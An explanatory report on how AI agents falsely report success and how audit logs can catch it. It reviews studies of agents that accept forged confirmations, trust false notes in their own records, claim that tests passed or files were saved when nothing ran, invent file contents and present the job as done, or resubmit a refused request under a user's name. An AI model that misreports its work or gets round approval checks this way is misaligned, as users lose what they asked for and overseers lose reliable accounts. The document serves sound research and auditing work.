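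Success mattered most to users. When both agents succeeded, users didn't consistently prefer the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. In 100 cases the researchers examined closely, users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed, if it had understood the request, made progress or tried to correct its own mistakes. This preference is reasonable for someone who can take over a half-finished task, but it means preference votes can't replace checking the result.

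Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. Some tasks need a question more than others, so the pattern doesn't prove that asking more would help a given agent. However, it fits the failures Wang and colleagues describe. Agents guessed at missing details, such as a file's location, instead of asking, and built further steps on the guess. They also lost track of information in long, repetitive tasks, and sometimes added text to a field instead of replacing what was there.

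The arena records every vote, so it can provide success rates, unlike the Village and the Reddit posts. But those rates apply to tasks that people made up to try out an agent on a borrowed computer. Someone who gives an agent access to their own email account may ask for different things, and won't have a second agent's attempt for comparison.

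## Experiments that compare the agent's record with the page

People who complain about an agent have already noticed that something went wrong. To find the false reports that nobody notices, researchers use websites and simulated systems whose stored data they can read, and compare that data with the agent's account. There are three gaps in which the account can go wrong, and the restaurant booking could have fallen into any of them:

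- between the action issued and its effect, as when the agent clicks "4" and the party size stays at 2
- between the effect and the agent's note of it, as when the field shows 2 and the agent writes "party size set to 4"
- between the notes and the final message, as when the agent notes that the click may have missed, then tells the user that a table for four is booked

### Websites that confirm a change they never saved

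An action can fail even though the page confirms it. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested how often agents catch this. Their benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. The agent attempts each task twice, once on the normal site and once after the researchers changed something, for example by hiding a button, adding a decoy record or slowing the network. The instruction and the required result stay the same, and a competent user could work around every change. A program checks the site's database after each attempt.

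In the most damaging kind of change, software intercepts the request that would save the user's work and returns a success code, but the database doesn't change. The agent has to open the record again to notice. Six agents made 504 runs with these forged confirmations and failed 70% of them. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return a purchase, a task it had passed on the normal site. It submitted the form, received the forged response and finished at step 5 without checking the order's status.

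The table covers all kinds of changes. The last column shows how many of the runs that the agent declared finished had in fact failed.

| Model | Passed, normal site | Passed, changed site | Failed, of runs declared finished on the changed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
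| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |

The last column includes some runs that are not quite false successes, because the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone. Of the runs Gemini 3.1 Pro declared finished, about 39% lacked a required change, and another 14% had every required change but also an unwanted one. The two Claude models declared only about 65% of their runs finished, compared with nearly all for the other four models, but their declarations were no more reliable.

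These six agents read the page as text. Yin and colleagues also gave three of the models only screenshots, and those agents passed just 10% to 34% of the tasks on the normal sites. On the changed sites, two of the three failed mostly by repeating an action that made no progress. The three declared at most about half of their runs finished, and 65% to 94% of the runs they declared finished had failed.

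Forged confirmations fooled people much less often than they fooled Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the tasks that human participants attempted, 20 mainly tested whether they checked the result. The participants passed 19 of these on the normal sites and 17 on the changed ones. On the full set of such tasks, Gemini's pass rate fell from 80% to 41%.

Agents also fail to check their results when nobody has planted a false message. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes agents that worked through a program's menus in a plausible order and declared success without looking for the exported file or the saved setting. Sometimes the problem is in the harness. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) reports that a web automation program called gemini-browser declared that it had saved a file when it hadn't written one. Nothing in the program checked for evidence of the file before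 accepting the task as complete.

### Five versions of the same step

In BreakingWeb's forged confirmations, the page misleads the agent. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite case, in which the page is right and the agent's own record is wrong. It tested decision models, which some agents use to choose the next action quickly and cheaply. Given the goal, the record of earlier steps and the current observation, a decision model assigns a probability to each option on a fixed list, without writing any text.

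In one example, the agent's goal is to turn on Wi-Fi. Its record lists a tap on the Wi-Fi switch and a note that it has completed the task, but the description of the current screen lists the switch as off. The decision model gave "stop" a probability of 65%, so the agent would have declared the task done.

To find out which part of the input caused such decisions, the researchers built five matched versions of each case. For the Wi-Fi task, they would look like this:

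| Version | Tap in the log | Note of success | Switch on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Yes | No | On |
| Done, with claim | Yes | Yes | On |
| Honest | No | No | Off |
| Logged | Yes | No | Off |
| Logged, with claim | Yes | Yes | Off |

Comparing two versions that differ in one respect isolates the effect of that difference. Let *p* be the probability that the model assigns to the option that treats the step as successful, such as stopping or buying:

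effect of the screen = ln *p*(done) − ln *p*(logged)

effect of the log entry = ln *p*(logged) − ln *p*(honest)

effect of the claim = ln *p*(logged, with claim) − ln *p*(logged)

An effect of 0.7 roughly doubles the probability. For a model called decider-4b on phone tasks, the screen, which showed whether the switch was on or off, had an effect of only 0.05, which raises the probability by about 5%. The log entry had an effect of 1.10, which triples the probability, and the claim had an effect of 0.80, which more than doubles it.

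The full experiment covers 1,235 decision points in three settings: screens from 245 Android apps, a text game of household chores called ALFWorld, and a simulated shop called WebShop. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested four models in each setting. In all 12 combinations of model and setting, either the log entry or the claim had a larger average effect than the observation. The next table shows how often the models went ahead in the fifth version, where the step had failed but was recorded as a success.

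| Model | Phones: stopped | ALFWorld: moved on | WebShop: bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Kev-4B | 96% | 80% | 53% |
| decider-12b | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| Jev | 88% | 95% | 99% |

A larger model, Kev-9B, gave the phone screen more weight than either the log entry or the claim alone. It still stopped after 65% of the failed steps that came with a false claim, perhaps because the log entry and the claim together outweighed the screen.

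Removing the record doesn't solve the problem, because the model also uses it to track progress through the task. Without the record, decider-4b failed to stop in 93% of the phone cases where the task was actually complete.

The false claims in these tests came from templates, so the researchers also checked whether a language model would write such claims itself. They showed Qwen3.5-9B the screen before and after each of 200 actions that had changed nothing, and gave it an existing Android agent's instructions for summarising a step, which ask the model to be critical. In 78 cases (39%), it reported that the action had succeeded. The same model judged which summaries claimed success, and nobody checked its judgments by hand. Three decision models declared the task complete in 77% to 94% of cases after reading the false summaries, compared with 26% to 48% after reading honest summaries of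 failed steps.

### Evidence of failure inside the model

A decision model may ignore the screen because it failed to extract the relevant information or because it extracted it but gave it too little weight. To distinguish these causes, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use numbers from partway through the model's computation to predict whether the last step worked. They measured each probe by the chance that it scores a successful step higher than a failed one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

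On phone cases where the record claimed success, the three models that could be probed scored between 0.51 and 0.61 by their own output, while the probes scored between 0.74 and 0.79. The information was often present inside the models, but their final decisions made little use of it. The probes were perfect in ALFWorld and WebShop, but this is less impressive because failures there leave fixed wording such as "Nothing happens", and a classifier that read only the input text was perfect too. On phones, a text classifier scored only 0.59.

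A further experiment located the layers where the record influences decider-4b's decision. The researchers copied the model's internal state at one layer from one version of a case into another and measured how much of the difference in the decision this restored. On phones, copying layer 24 of 32 restored 60% of the screen's effect but only 25% of the claim's. Copying layer 30 restored 62% of the claim's effect.

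They used the probe to build a veto called EviGate. If the decision model chooses to stop, move on or buy when the probe indicates that the last step failed, EviGate blocks that choice and the agent takes the next best option. In live runs, they made actions fail silently 30% of the time in ALFWorld and WebShop, and 40% of the time on first attempts in a phone simulator. EviGate raised task success by 18.7 points in ALFWorld, 5.0 in WebShop and 5.1 in the simulator.

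| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Phone simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 42.5% | 8.5% | 77.2% |
| Random vetoes, about as many | 58.2% | 4.5% | 77.6% |
| Asking the model whether the step worked | 61.2% | 7.0% | 83.2% |
| EviGate | 61.2% | 13.5% | 82.4% |

The veto helped most in ALFWorld, but detecting failures contributed least to the gain there. About 80% of the steps it checked had failed, so blocking at random worked nearly as well, and the remaining 3-point advantage could be chance. The WebShop result is better evidence for the probe because random vetoes made the agent do worse there. With the probe's veto, the agent still met only 27 of 200 shopping goals, compared with 17 without a veto. After a blocked purchase, it often kept browsing instead of selecting the missing option.

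EviGate also needs examples from the agent it will monitor. A version trained on the matched cases blocked 95% of purchases in WebShop, and success fell to 2.5%. Similarly, fine-tuning the decision model, decider-4b, on phone cases cut its wrong stops from 91% to 47% on new apps but changed nothing in the other two settings.

These experiments mostly used small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, and every model read text descriptions rather than screenshots. A large model that reasons in writing before it acts might notice that the switch is off. The researchers also constructed the failures, so the 53–100% range measures what the models do after a silent failure with a false record, not how often such failures occur.

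### Progress reports from newer models

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) checked progress reports from models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In the telephone-support tasks they used from τ²-bench, an agent helps a simulated customer using software tools, without a graphical interface. The agent had to end each message to the customer with a label for the stage of the work: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or finished. A program replayed the conversation up to that point and determined the correct label from the state of the simulated system.

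GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4.1 labelled at least 90% of the messages correctly before they had changed anything and about 88% once the task was complete. Between those points, they were right at most 11.5% of the time. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels at that point were for a stage the model had already passed. In the remaining errors, the model labelled the task finished too early. This mistake is more dangerous because the software may then stop the run. In one run, an agent ended the task with a connection speed of 27.5 Mbps when the task required at least 200.

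GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness. It labelled all 726 of its mid-task messages correctly but only 48.1% of those it sent after the task was complete, and every error at that point named an earlier stage. The strict scoring program rejected extra formatting around Astra's labels, so these are its results after the researchers removed that formatting. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern. Part of the weakness may be a matter of interpretation, because some tasks end when the agent transfers the customer to a person, before the customer's problem is solved.

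An agent that underestimates its progress is less likely to falsely reassure the user, but it may book a second table on a website if it mistakes a finished booking for an unfinished one.

### What final reports leave out

Even accurate notes can lead to a poor final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final messages with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The log lists each command and file operation that the agent issued. From each final message, a language model extracted the separate claims, such as "fixed the login bug". Simple rules, and a language model where the rules failed, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. The researchers defined omission as:

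omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report refers to) / (all logged actions)

The average omission score was 0.906, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. The high score mostly reflects brevity, since few developers want a list of every file that the agent opened. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so even if each claim matched a different action, omission would be 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. But reports leave out so much that the final message can't replace the log. When a model tried to reconstruct the types of action in a session from the report alone, it scored only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

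False claims matter more to a user than omissions. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich read a sample of claims beside the logs, the unsupported ones followed two patterns:

- The agent reported an outcome without the action that would produce it. One report read "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another announced that the changes were on the remote server, although the log contained no command to send them there.
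- The agent gave a count that nothing in the log supported, such as "modified 39 files" after a handful of edits.

It is unknown how common unsupported claims are, because the language model used to check them failed validation. In a sample of 99 claims, the model found support in the log for 66, while a person found support for only 36. The researchers report that the model judged 35.3% of claims overall to be unsupported, but they draw no conclusion from that figure. The true rate is probably higher, because the model was too lenient.

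The further the work strayed from the agent's original plan, the more the agent's report also resembled that plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). The researchers reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading and writing, and measured how closely the report matched each of the other two. When the agent had followed its plan, the report usually matched the log better. The drift towards the plan is what one would expect if agents build their final messages partly from statements of intention, like the line "Set party size to 4" that an agent writes before it clicks.

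All the agents in this study write software, and 83% of the sessions came from one product, Claude Code. A coding agent's log is more informative than a list of clicks, since a reader can tell the purpose of a command to run the tests more easily than that of a click at (640, 702). The researchers considered extending the study to graphical interfaces, but one of the two public collections they looked at stores actions and screen coordinates without any text the agent wrote.

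### How many failures end in a report of success

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues cite a finding that 45–76% of agents' failures on two tests were false successes. The range comes from Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, but it omits the telephone-support tasks on τ²-bench, where false successes made up 3% of failures. They made up 45% in that test's airline tasks, about 48% in its retail tasks and 75.8% on AppWorld, where agents use the programming interfaces of simulated email, payment and shopping apps.

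These figures are shares of failed runs, and most τ²-bench runs succeeded. About one in ten of all airline and retail runs was a false success, but only 15 of the 4,050 telephone-support runs were. A user who doesn't yet know whether a run failed needs these shares of all runs. Both sets of figures depend on how the study identified false successes. For τ²-bench, a program searched the last message for phrases such as "successfully", and it left a fifth of the failures unclassified. People who read 200 of the classified messages agreed with the program on 91.5% of them.

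The AppWorld figure needs more caution because it comes from old models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and covers only failed runs in which the agent reported an explicit status. Advani also left out two agent designs that always report "success" when they finish, since their status carries no information.

On τ²-bench, false successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, between 30% and 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's written reasoning didn't prevent these errors. In its false successes, the reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

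The rate may be low in telephone support because the simulated customer can check the device to see whether the repair worked, while in the airline and retail tasks only the agent has access to the system. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telephone support is the only domain in the test where the customer can check.

Neither test has agents operate a screen, so the rates may differ for computer-use agents. Splitting a task among several agents adds another risk. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that in a system that splits desktop tasks this way, each agent sees only its own part, so every part can look finished while the whole is wrong.

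False reports can also do harm in the middle of a run, when the agent builds later steps on them. In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) classify these errors as "state" violations, part of a scheme for auditing recorded runs. An agent commits one when it loses track of its progress, repeats an action or misreports what a tool did. In their example, an email tool returns an error, and the agent tells the user that the email was sent. False statements about the outside world fall under a separate "factual" category. For instance, one agent invented a Miami hotel's address after its lookup timed out. If it had only claimed that the lookup succeeded, that would have been a state violation.

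The benchmark measures how well a model can find faults. It can't show how common either kind is, because 536 of its 596 runs are synthetic and the researchers inserted the faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at separating unsafe runs from safe ones, compared with 91 for people. It scored 36 at locating the faulty step and naming the exact type of fault, compared with 73 for people.

### Mistakes and deception

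Newer models may make fewer false claims about their work, but the published figures don't quite measure this. On OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, the rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes the benchmark as a test of inaccurate claims about the model's own capabilities and what its tools allow. An agent that offers to phone a restaurant when it can't make calls would presumably fail, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent reports a booking it never made. In Anthropic's automated audit, which addresses that question more directly, Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

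These rates don't separate mistakes from deception. A false report is a mistake if the agent had no sign that the action failed, or had one and overlooked it. To call it deception, we would need evidence that the agent treated the statement as false and made it to mislead. The forged confirmations in BreakingWeb clearly produce mistakes, since the agent repeats what the website displayed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich make no finding about intent and note that an agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described.

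The probes in *Claim Laundering* are classifiers that could detect from the models' internal states that the step had failed. This doesn't show that the models used that information, let alone that they chose to hide it. The decision models also didn't write the false records they acted on.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that made up a file's contents when a download tool was unavailable, then presented the job as done instead of reporting the failure. This is harder to excuse as a mistake, because an agent that invents a replacement has evidently registered that the original is missing. Even so, it might not have aimed to mislead the user. It might have learned in training that a result that looks finished earns more reward than an admission of failure. An agent's written reasoning could sometimes show whether it meant to mislead, as in the few dozen AI Village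 cases where an agent stated that it would make something up.

Which remedy will work depends on why agents misreport. If they don't look, making them reopen the order page before they finish should prevent many false reports. But an agent willing to mislead could see two guests on the page and still report four.

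## What logging software captures and what an audit needs

The harness writes the action log automatically, so an agent that misreports its work in the final message can still leave an accurate log. But a log can omit changes, list actions that had no effect, or contain too little detail to be useful. These faults matter in an audit, where someone uses the records to reconstruct what an agent did and check whether it followed the rules.

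### When a log matches the world

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a condition for a correct log. Every change in the world must have one matching entry, and every entry for a completed action must have one matching change. To check this, a program compares the state of the world before and after a run and writes down each change as a pair, the operation and its target. Let *D* be the list of these pairs, and let *S* be the list of pairs from log entries that report success. The log passes if

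*D* = *S*

where order doesn't matter but repetition does. Suppose the log reports that an agent added a kettle to a shopping cart once. If the cart contains one new kettle, both lists contain (add, kettle) once and the log passes. If the cart contains two, *D* has the pair twice and *S* has it once, so the log fails.

Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, describes four ways in which the lists can differ. Each could happen in an online shop:

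| Failure | In a shopping cart | What the comparison finds |
|---|---|---|
| Unlogged change | The agent adds a kettle, and the shop adds a donation with it. The log lists only the kettle. | A change without an entry |
| Entry without a change | The log reports that the agent added a kettle, but its session had expired and the cart is empty. | An entry without a change |
| Partial change logged as a failure | The agent adds a kettle and a toaster in one request. The shop adds the kettle and then returns an error, so the log marks the whole action as failed. | A change without a successful entry |
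| Change to the wrong target | The log reports a black kettle, but the product list moved just before the click and the cart contains a white one. | One of each |

The unlogged changes Metere describes come from agents that bypass an approval check, but a shop that adds its own items causes the same mismatch between the log and the cart. If a change only partly succeeds and the agent sees an error and tries again, the cart can end up with a duplicate item, such as a second kettle.

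The comparison can't always identify the cause. If the shop adds a donation and the kettle never reaches the cart, each list has a pair the other lacks. The program would report a wrong target, although two separate things went wrong.

Metere tested the condition in 27,000 simulated runs in which agents read and changed files. A fifth of the runs had no fault, and the rest each had one planted fault. The check found every fault and raised no false alarms. This mainly confirms that the program makes the comparison correctly, because the condition covers the planted faults by definition. Metere works for Enclawed, whose software the proposal is based on.

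### Mistakes that a matching log allows

The restaurant booking from the first section would pass this test, even though the reservation is for two people instead of four. The log records one submitted booking, and the restaurant's database contains one new reservation. The test compares only the operation and its target, as Metere acknowledges. A stricter version could include the party size in each pair, but the harness would then have to log the value the form sent, not just a click at (640, 702).

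An agent can also read private data without changing anything. If it opens the user's medical messages while looking for a receipt, both lists stay the same. They would also stay the same if the agent then shared the messages' contents through a channel that neither list covers.

Changes by other people can cause false alarms. If someone else in the household adds a toaster to a shared cart during the run, the program detects an unlogged change and may attribute it to the agent. A matching log also doesn't show that the user wanted the changes. An agent that ordered ten unwanted kettles would pass if it logged all ten.

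Obtaining *D* is the hardest part on a live website. A customer can't inspect a shop's database the way Metere's program could inspect every file before and after a run.

### Entries that exist but explain little

A log can list every action and still be nearly useless to an auditor. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor can tell that the agent used the database, but not whose records it read.

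The paper, first released in April 2026, measures these two qualities separately:

action coverage = (relevant actions with at least one recorded detail) / (all relevant actions)

record fidelity = the average, over the recorded actions, of (needed details recorded) / (details needed)

The four relevant actions in the restaurant run are choosing the date, choosing the party size, choosing the time and submitting the form. Suppose an auditor needs to know when each action happened, which control the agent clicked and what value resulted. A log of times and coordinates has 100% coverage because it includes all four actions. Its fidelity is only 33% because it supplies just one of the three details, the time. Coordinates don't identify a control without a picture of the page, and the log doesn't record the resulting values.

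Screenshots would supply the missing details for the date, the time and the submission, raising fidelity to 83%. The log would still lack details about the party size, the one thing that went wrong, so high average fidelity can hide the most important gap.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a detail that no log entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are. They therefore let a check return "undecidable" as well as "comply" or "violate".

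An auditor also needs to know what happened around an action. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's attempt to send an email. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't distinguish this run from one in which nothing was blocked or one in which the agent bypassed the rule.

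### What the inspection of agent software found

Nian and colleagues argue that most agent software isn't ready for an audit, but their evidence is indirect. A program scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and reported 617 security flaws, rating 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The researchers reason that software with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

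That is plausible, but they didn't run the six agents and count what their logs contained. Some of the findings may also be false alarms, since the program put only 134 of them in its highest confidence tier. A later version of the same scanner examined OpenClaw, the harness used in ClawBench, and classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of these arose because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges, so the false-positive rate may be lower for the other projects.

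Detailed logging doesn't have to slow an agent down noticeably. Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers, checks each tool call before it runs and stores the tool's name, its full arguments, its output and the decision to allow or block it. Checking and recording added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

For a click, though, those fields may contain only coordinates and "OK". A useful log entry would also include the name of the control, the value of the form field after the click and the site's response.

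### Requested actions, completed actions and unknown results

A log should also distinguish what the agent requested from what took effect. Metere's design does this with separate entries for the request, the decision to allow it and the result, linked by a shared number.

*AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026), an agent-assessment system released in October, shows why the distinction matters. In one simulated task, an agent working for a user called Alice had to resolve a support ticket. Its first request named "audit" as the person resolving the ticket, and the simulated system refused it. The agent then made the request in Alice's name, and the system accepted it.

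AgentEval records a request separately from its effect, so it passed the run and kept the evidence of the refused attempt. A check of the final state would have missed that attempt, and a check that counted every request as a completed action would have wrongly reported that the agent had resolved a ticket under the wrong name.

It can also return the verdict "unknown". Gao assessed 32 runs in simulated systems for permissions, refunds and unclear requests. Of the 30 that finished, 23 passed, 2 failed and 5 were unknown. In those five, the agent asked for clarification but received no trustworthy reply, so it was unclear which document it should produce. A simpler check, based only on whether the finished document existed, marked all five as failures.

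The success rate is 77% if the five unknown runs count as failures and 93% if they count as successes. Gao cautions that these figures are not bounds on a true success rate, because nobody had defined success for the unknown runs.

In a separate study, Gao tested how checkers respond to missing evidence. Agents had attempted 192 shopping-support tasks that each included a return, and they completed the return correctly in 187. Gao then copied the records, leaving out the details needed to check the returns. An ordinary checker marked all 192 copies as failures, while one that first tested whether the evidence was complete marked them all as unknown.

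Someone with only the screenshots should mark the restaurant booking "unknown" and change the verdict to "fail" after seeing the reservation for two.

### Evidence from a website the user doesn't own

Without the site's database, users have to rely on other evidence, and each source covers a different part of the process.

| Evidence | Who keeps it | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
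| Action log | The harness | Which actions the agent issued, and when | Whether they had any effect |
| Screenshots | The harness | What the page displayed | Anything off screen, and whether the site saved the change |
| Network requests | The browser or harness | What the browser sent and how the site replied | Whether the site stored it correctly |
| Confirmation email | The user's email provider | That the site registered the order, with some of its details | Details the site left out, and actions that trigger no email |
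| Account history | The website | What the site has stored | Fields it doesn't display, and earlier versions of a changed order |

The harness's records can all lack the same detail, so agreement between them is weak evidence. In the restaurant run, the log and the screenshots agree, but neither shows the party size. A captured request like those ClawBench uses would show it.

Account history is usually the best evidence of the five because it comes from what the site stored. Unlike a captured network reply, it would have exposed BreakingWeb's forged confirmations. But some restaurants take bookings without an account, in which case the user may have to call to check.

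The agent may misread the account page, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it looked for its own blog comment. Saving a copy of the page lets someone else check the agent's reading.

### What tamper-evident logs can prove

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has altered the log since the run. One common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. Each entry's hash also depends on the previous one:

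*h<sub>i</sub>* = hash(*h<sub>i−1</sub>*, *r<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is entry *i*. If someone edits entry 4, its stored hash no longer matches. Recalculating that hash breaks the link to entry 5, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so an outsider should also keep a copy of the latest hash, or it should carry a digital signature.

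Nian and colleagues rank these protections in four levels: none, a log that accepts only new entries, a hash-chained log and a signed log. They found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they reviewed.

Protecting a log against tampering doesn't make its entries true. If the harness writes "party size set to 4" while the field shows 2, a hash chain will preserve the false entry. Signing an old log doesn't help much either, because the signature can't show whether someone altered the log beforehand.

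An unaltered file can also be attached to the wrong case. In the restaurant example, this would be a genuine screenshot of somebody else's reservation. Gao tested this problem with 48 altered sets of evidence. In 36 of them, the files were intact but no longer belonged with the assessment, for instance because the task specification had changed. All 36 passed a check of the hashes alone.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

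Metere's request entries include the agent's reasoning, but the model generates that text, and it may omit what determined the action. For example, when agents in the AI Village wrote false emails, their reasoning mostly showed no intention to make anything up.

The decision models in *Claim Laundering* show how a stated reason could mislead an auditor. If a model that stopped because a note falsely reported success were asked why, it might write that the task looked complete. That answer would sound sensible but wouldn't reveal that the model had given the note more weight than the screen.

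The researchers found the real cause by comparing matched versions of each case, which an auditor can't do with the log of a single run. An auditor can use stated reasons to decide what to investigate, but should look for other evidence before settling on a cause.

### What ChatGPT's users and administrators get

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator, but the help page *ChatGPT agent* still gives the old data terms. Chats, browsing history and screenshots stayed available until the user deleted them, and OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days. The product took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser.

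Companies could retrieve the conversations through OpenAI's compliance logs, but the logs left out the agent's individual actions. An employer could therefore read the agent's report of a booking without seeing the clicks behind it.

The replacement is ChatGPT Work, which can use a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, users can follow the agent's progress in the conversation, and the agent is designed to ask for confirmation before a booking or payment. Passwords entered in the secure sign-in form go directly to the remote browser and aren't visible to the model. The page advises users to check the result and refers them to ChatGPT's general data settings, but it doesn't mention an action log or say how long OpenAI keeps screenshots.

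Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces can get more records through logs that, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, accept new entries but don't allow changes to old ones. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, so a company that needs them longer has to keep downloading them. Elastic, whose software collects them, says they include messages, requests to connected apps, tool calls by the coding product Codex and runs of custom agents. OpenAI's documentation doesn't specify whether they include clicks or screenshots from the cloud browser, so a company should test this before relying on the logs for an audit.

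### What Claude in Chrome keeps

Administrators of Team and Enterprise plans can choose which websites Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, can visit. On several plans, the extension's side panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and these sessions are saved in the user's history. Anthropic doesn't support the extension under zero data retention agreements, which would require it to keep none of a customer's data. The guide for administrators doesn't describe a log of the agent's clicks or give a retention period.

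Administrators of Anthropic's Cowork can decide whether users may import cookies from other browsers into its built-in browser. Anthropic says changes to this setting appear in the compliance interface, but not as a separate event in the exported audit log. A record of such a change could help explain how an agent gained access to a site, but not what it did there.

CodeNote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan Without Upgrading*, an undated post on a developer's blog, reports that Anthropic excludes Cowork from audit logs, the compliance interface and data exports. Administrators can instead send events such as tool calls to their own monitoring system. The post describes Cowork as a research preview, so its account may be out of date.

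Manus, which sells a general-purpose agent, has a more detailed export format. It records each tool call and its result as separate events and gives all events from one turn the same number. It leaves out the events' contents unless a customer requests them. In Nian and colleagues' terms, the default export could have high coverage but low fidelity.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes logging compulsory for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that filter job applications or assess whether people qualify for credit. Three articles set out the main duties:

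- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 26 places the same six-month minimum on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

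Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the six-month period. Article 12 lists what logs must contain only for certain biometric systems. For other systems, it requires records suited to the system's purpose but does not specify how much detail about a click would be enough.

These duties generally wouldn't apply to an agent that books restaurant tables, but they probably would if an employer used the same agent to screen job applicants. People who use an agent for private purposes don't count as deployers.

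A deployer is required to keep logs only if they are under its control. If a vendor runs the browser and never gives the deployer a list of clicks, the deployer may have little to keep. A deployer that relies on OpenAI's compliance logs would have to download them, because OpenAI keeps them for only 30 days, much less than the required six months.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Companies should check the amended Act before relying on the original dates.

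### The privacy cost of full recording

A complete recording would make an audit easier, but it could also expose a lot of private information. When an agent searches an inbox for a receipt, the recording may include messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. Network requests can contain passwords and card numbers. Anyone who gained access to a year of these recordings would learn far more about the user than the audit required.

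Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with laws that require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest recording selectively, removing sensitive details, encrypting the records or storing hashes instead of the original data. They don't establish which of these methods would leave enough evidence for an audit.

Hashes protect privacy less well when a field has few possible values. If a log stored only a hash of the party size, anyone could hash the numbers from 1 to 20 and find the match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but someone then has to keep that value for the auditor.

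Leaving data out of a log can also make an audit harder. ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which protected passwords and card details. But if the user took over to pay and also changed the order, the screenshots wouldn't show who made the change.

For errands like the restaurant booking, the best compromise is probably to record the final, hard-to-reverse step in detail and keep less of the browsing before it. The date, time, party size and the site's reply would show this mistake more clearly than many screenshots of menus and calendars. A developer who wants to know why an agent got sidetracked also needs the earlier steps, but could collect them on test accounts whose inboxes contain no real person's messages.

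## Whether people can find errors by reading the log

Even a complete and accurate log is of little use if its readers overlook the agent's mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with twelve people, to test how well people find errors. All participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with AI agents. They used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for supervising a computer-use agent, or displays based on it. Magentic-UI lists the agent's plan and every action, with a summary of each group of actions, beside screenshots of the browser.

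### Three items in the log, two in the cart

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could watch it, change its plan or take over the browser. The tasks were to put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits.

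Participants working with the agent got the aquarium task wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could get a different price. Only two participants noticed this.

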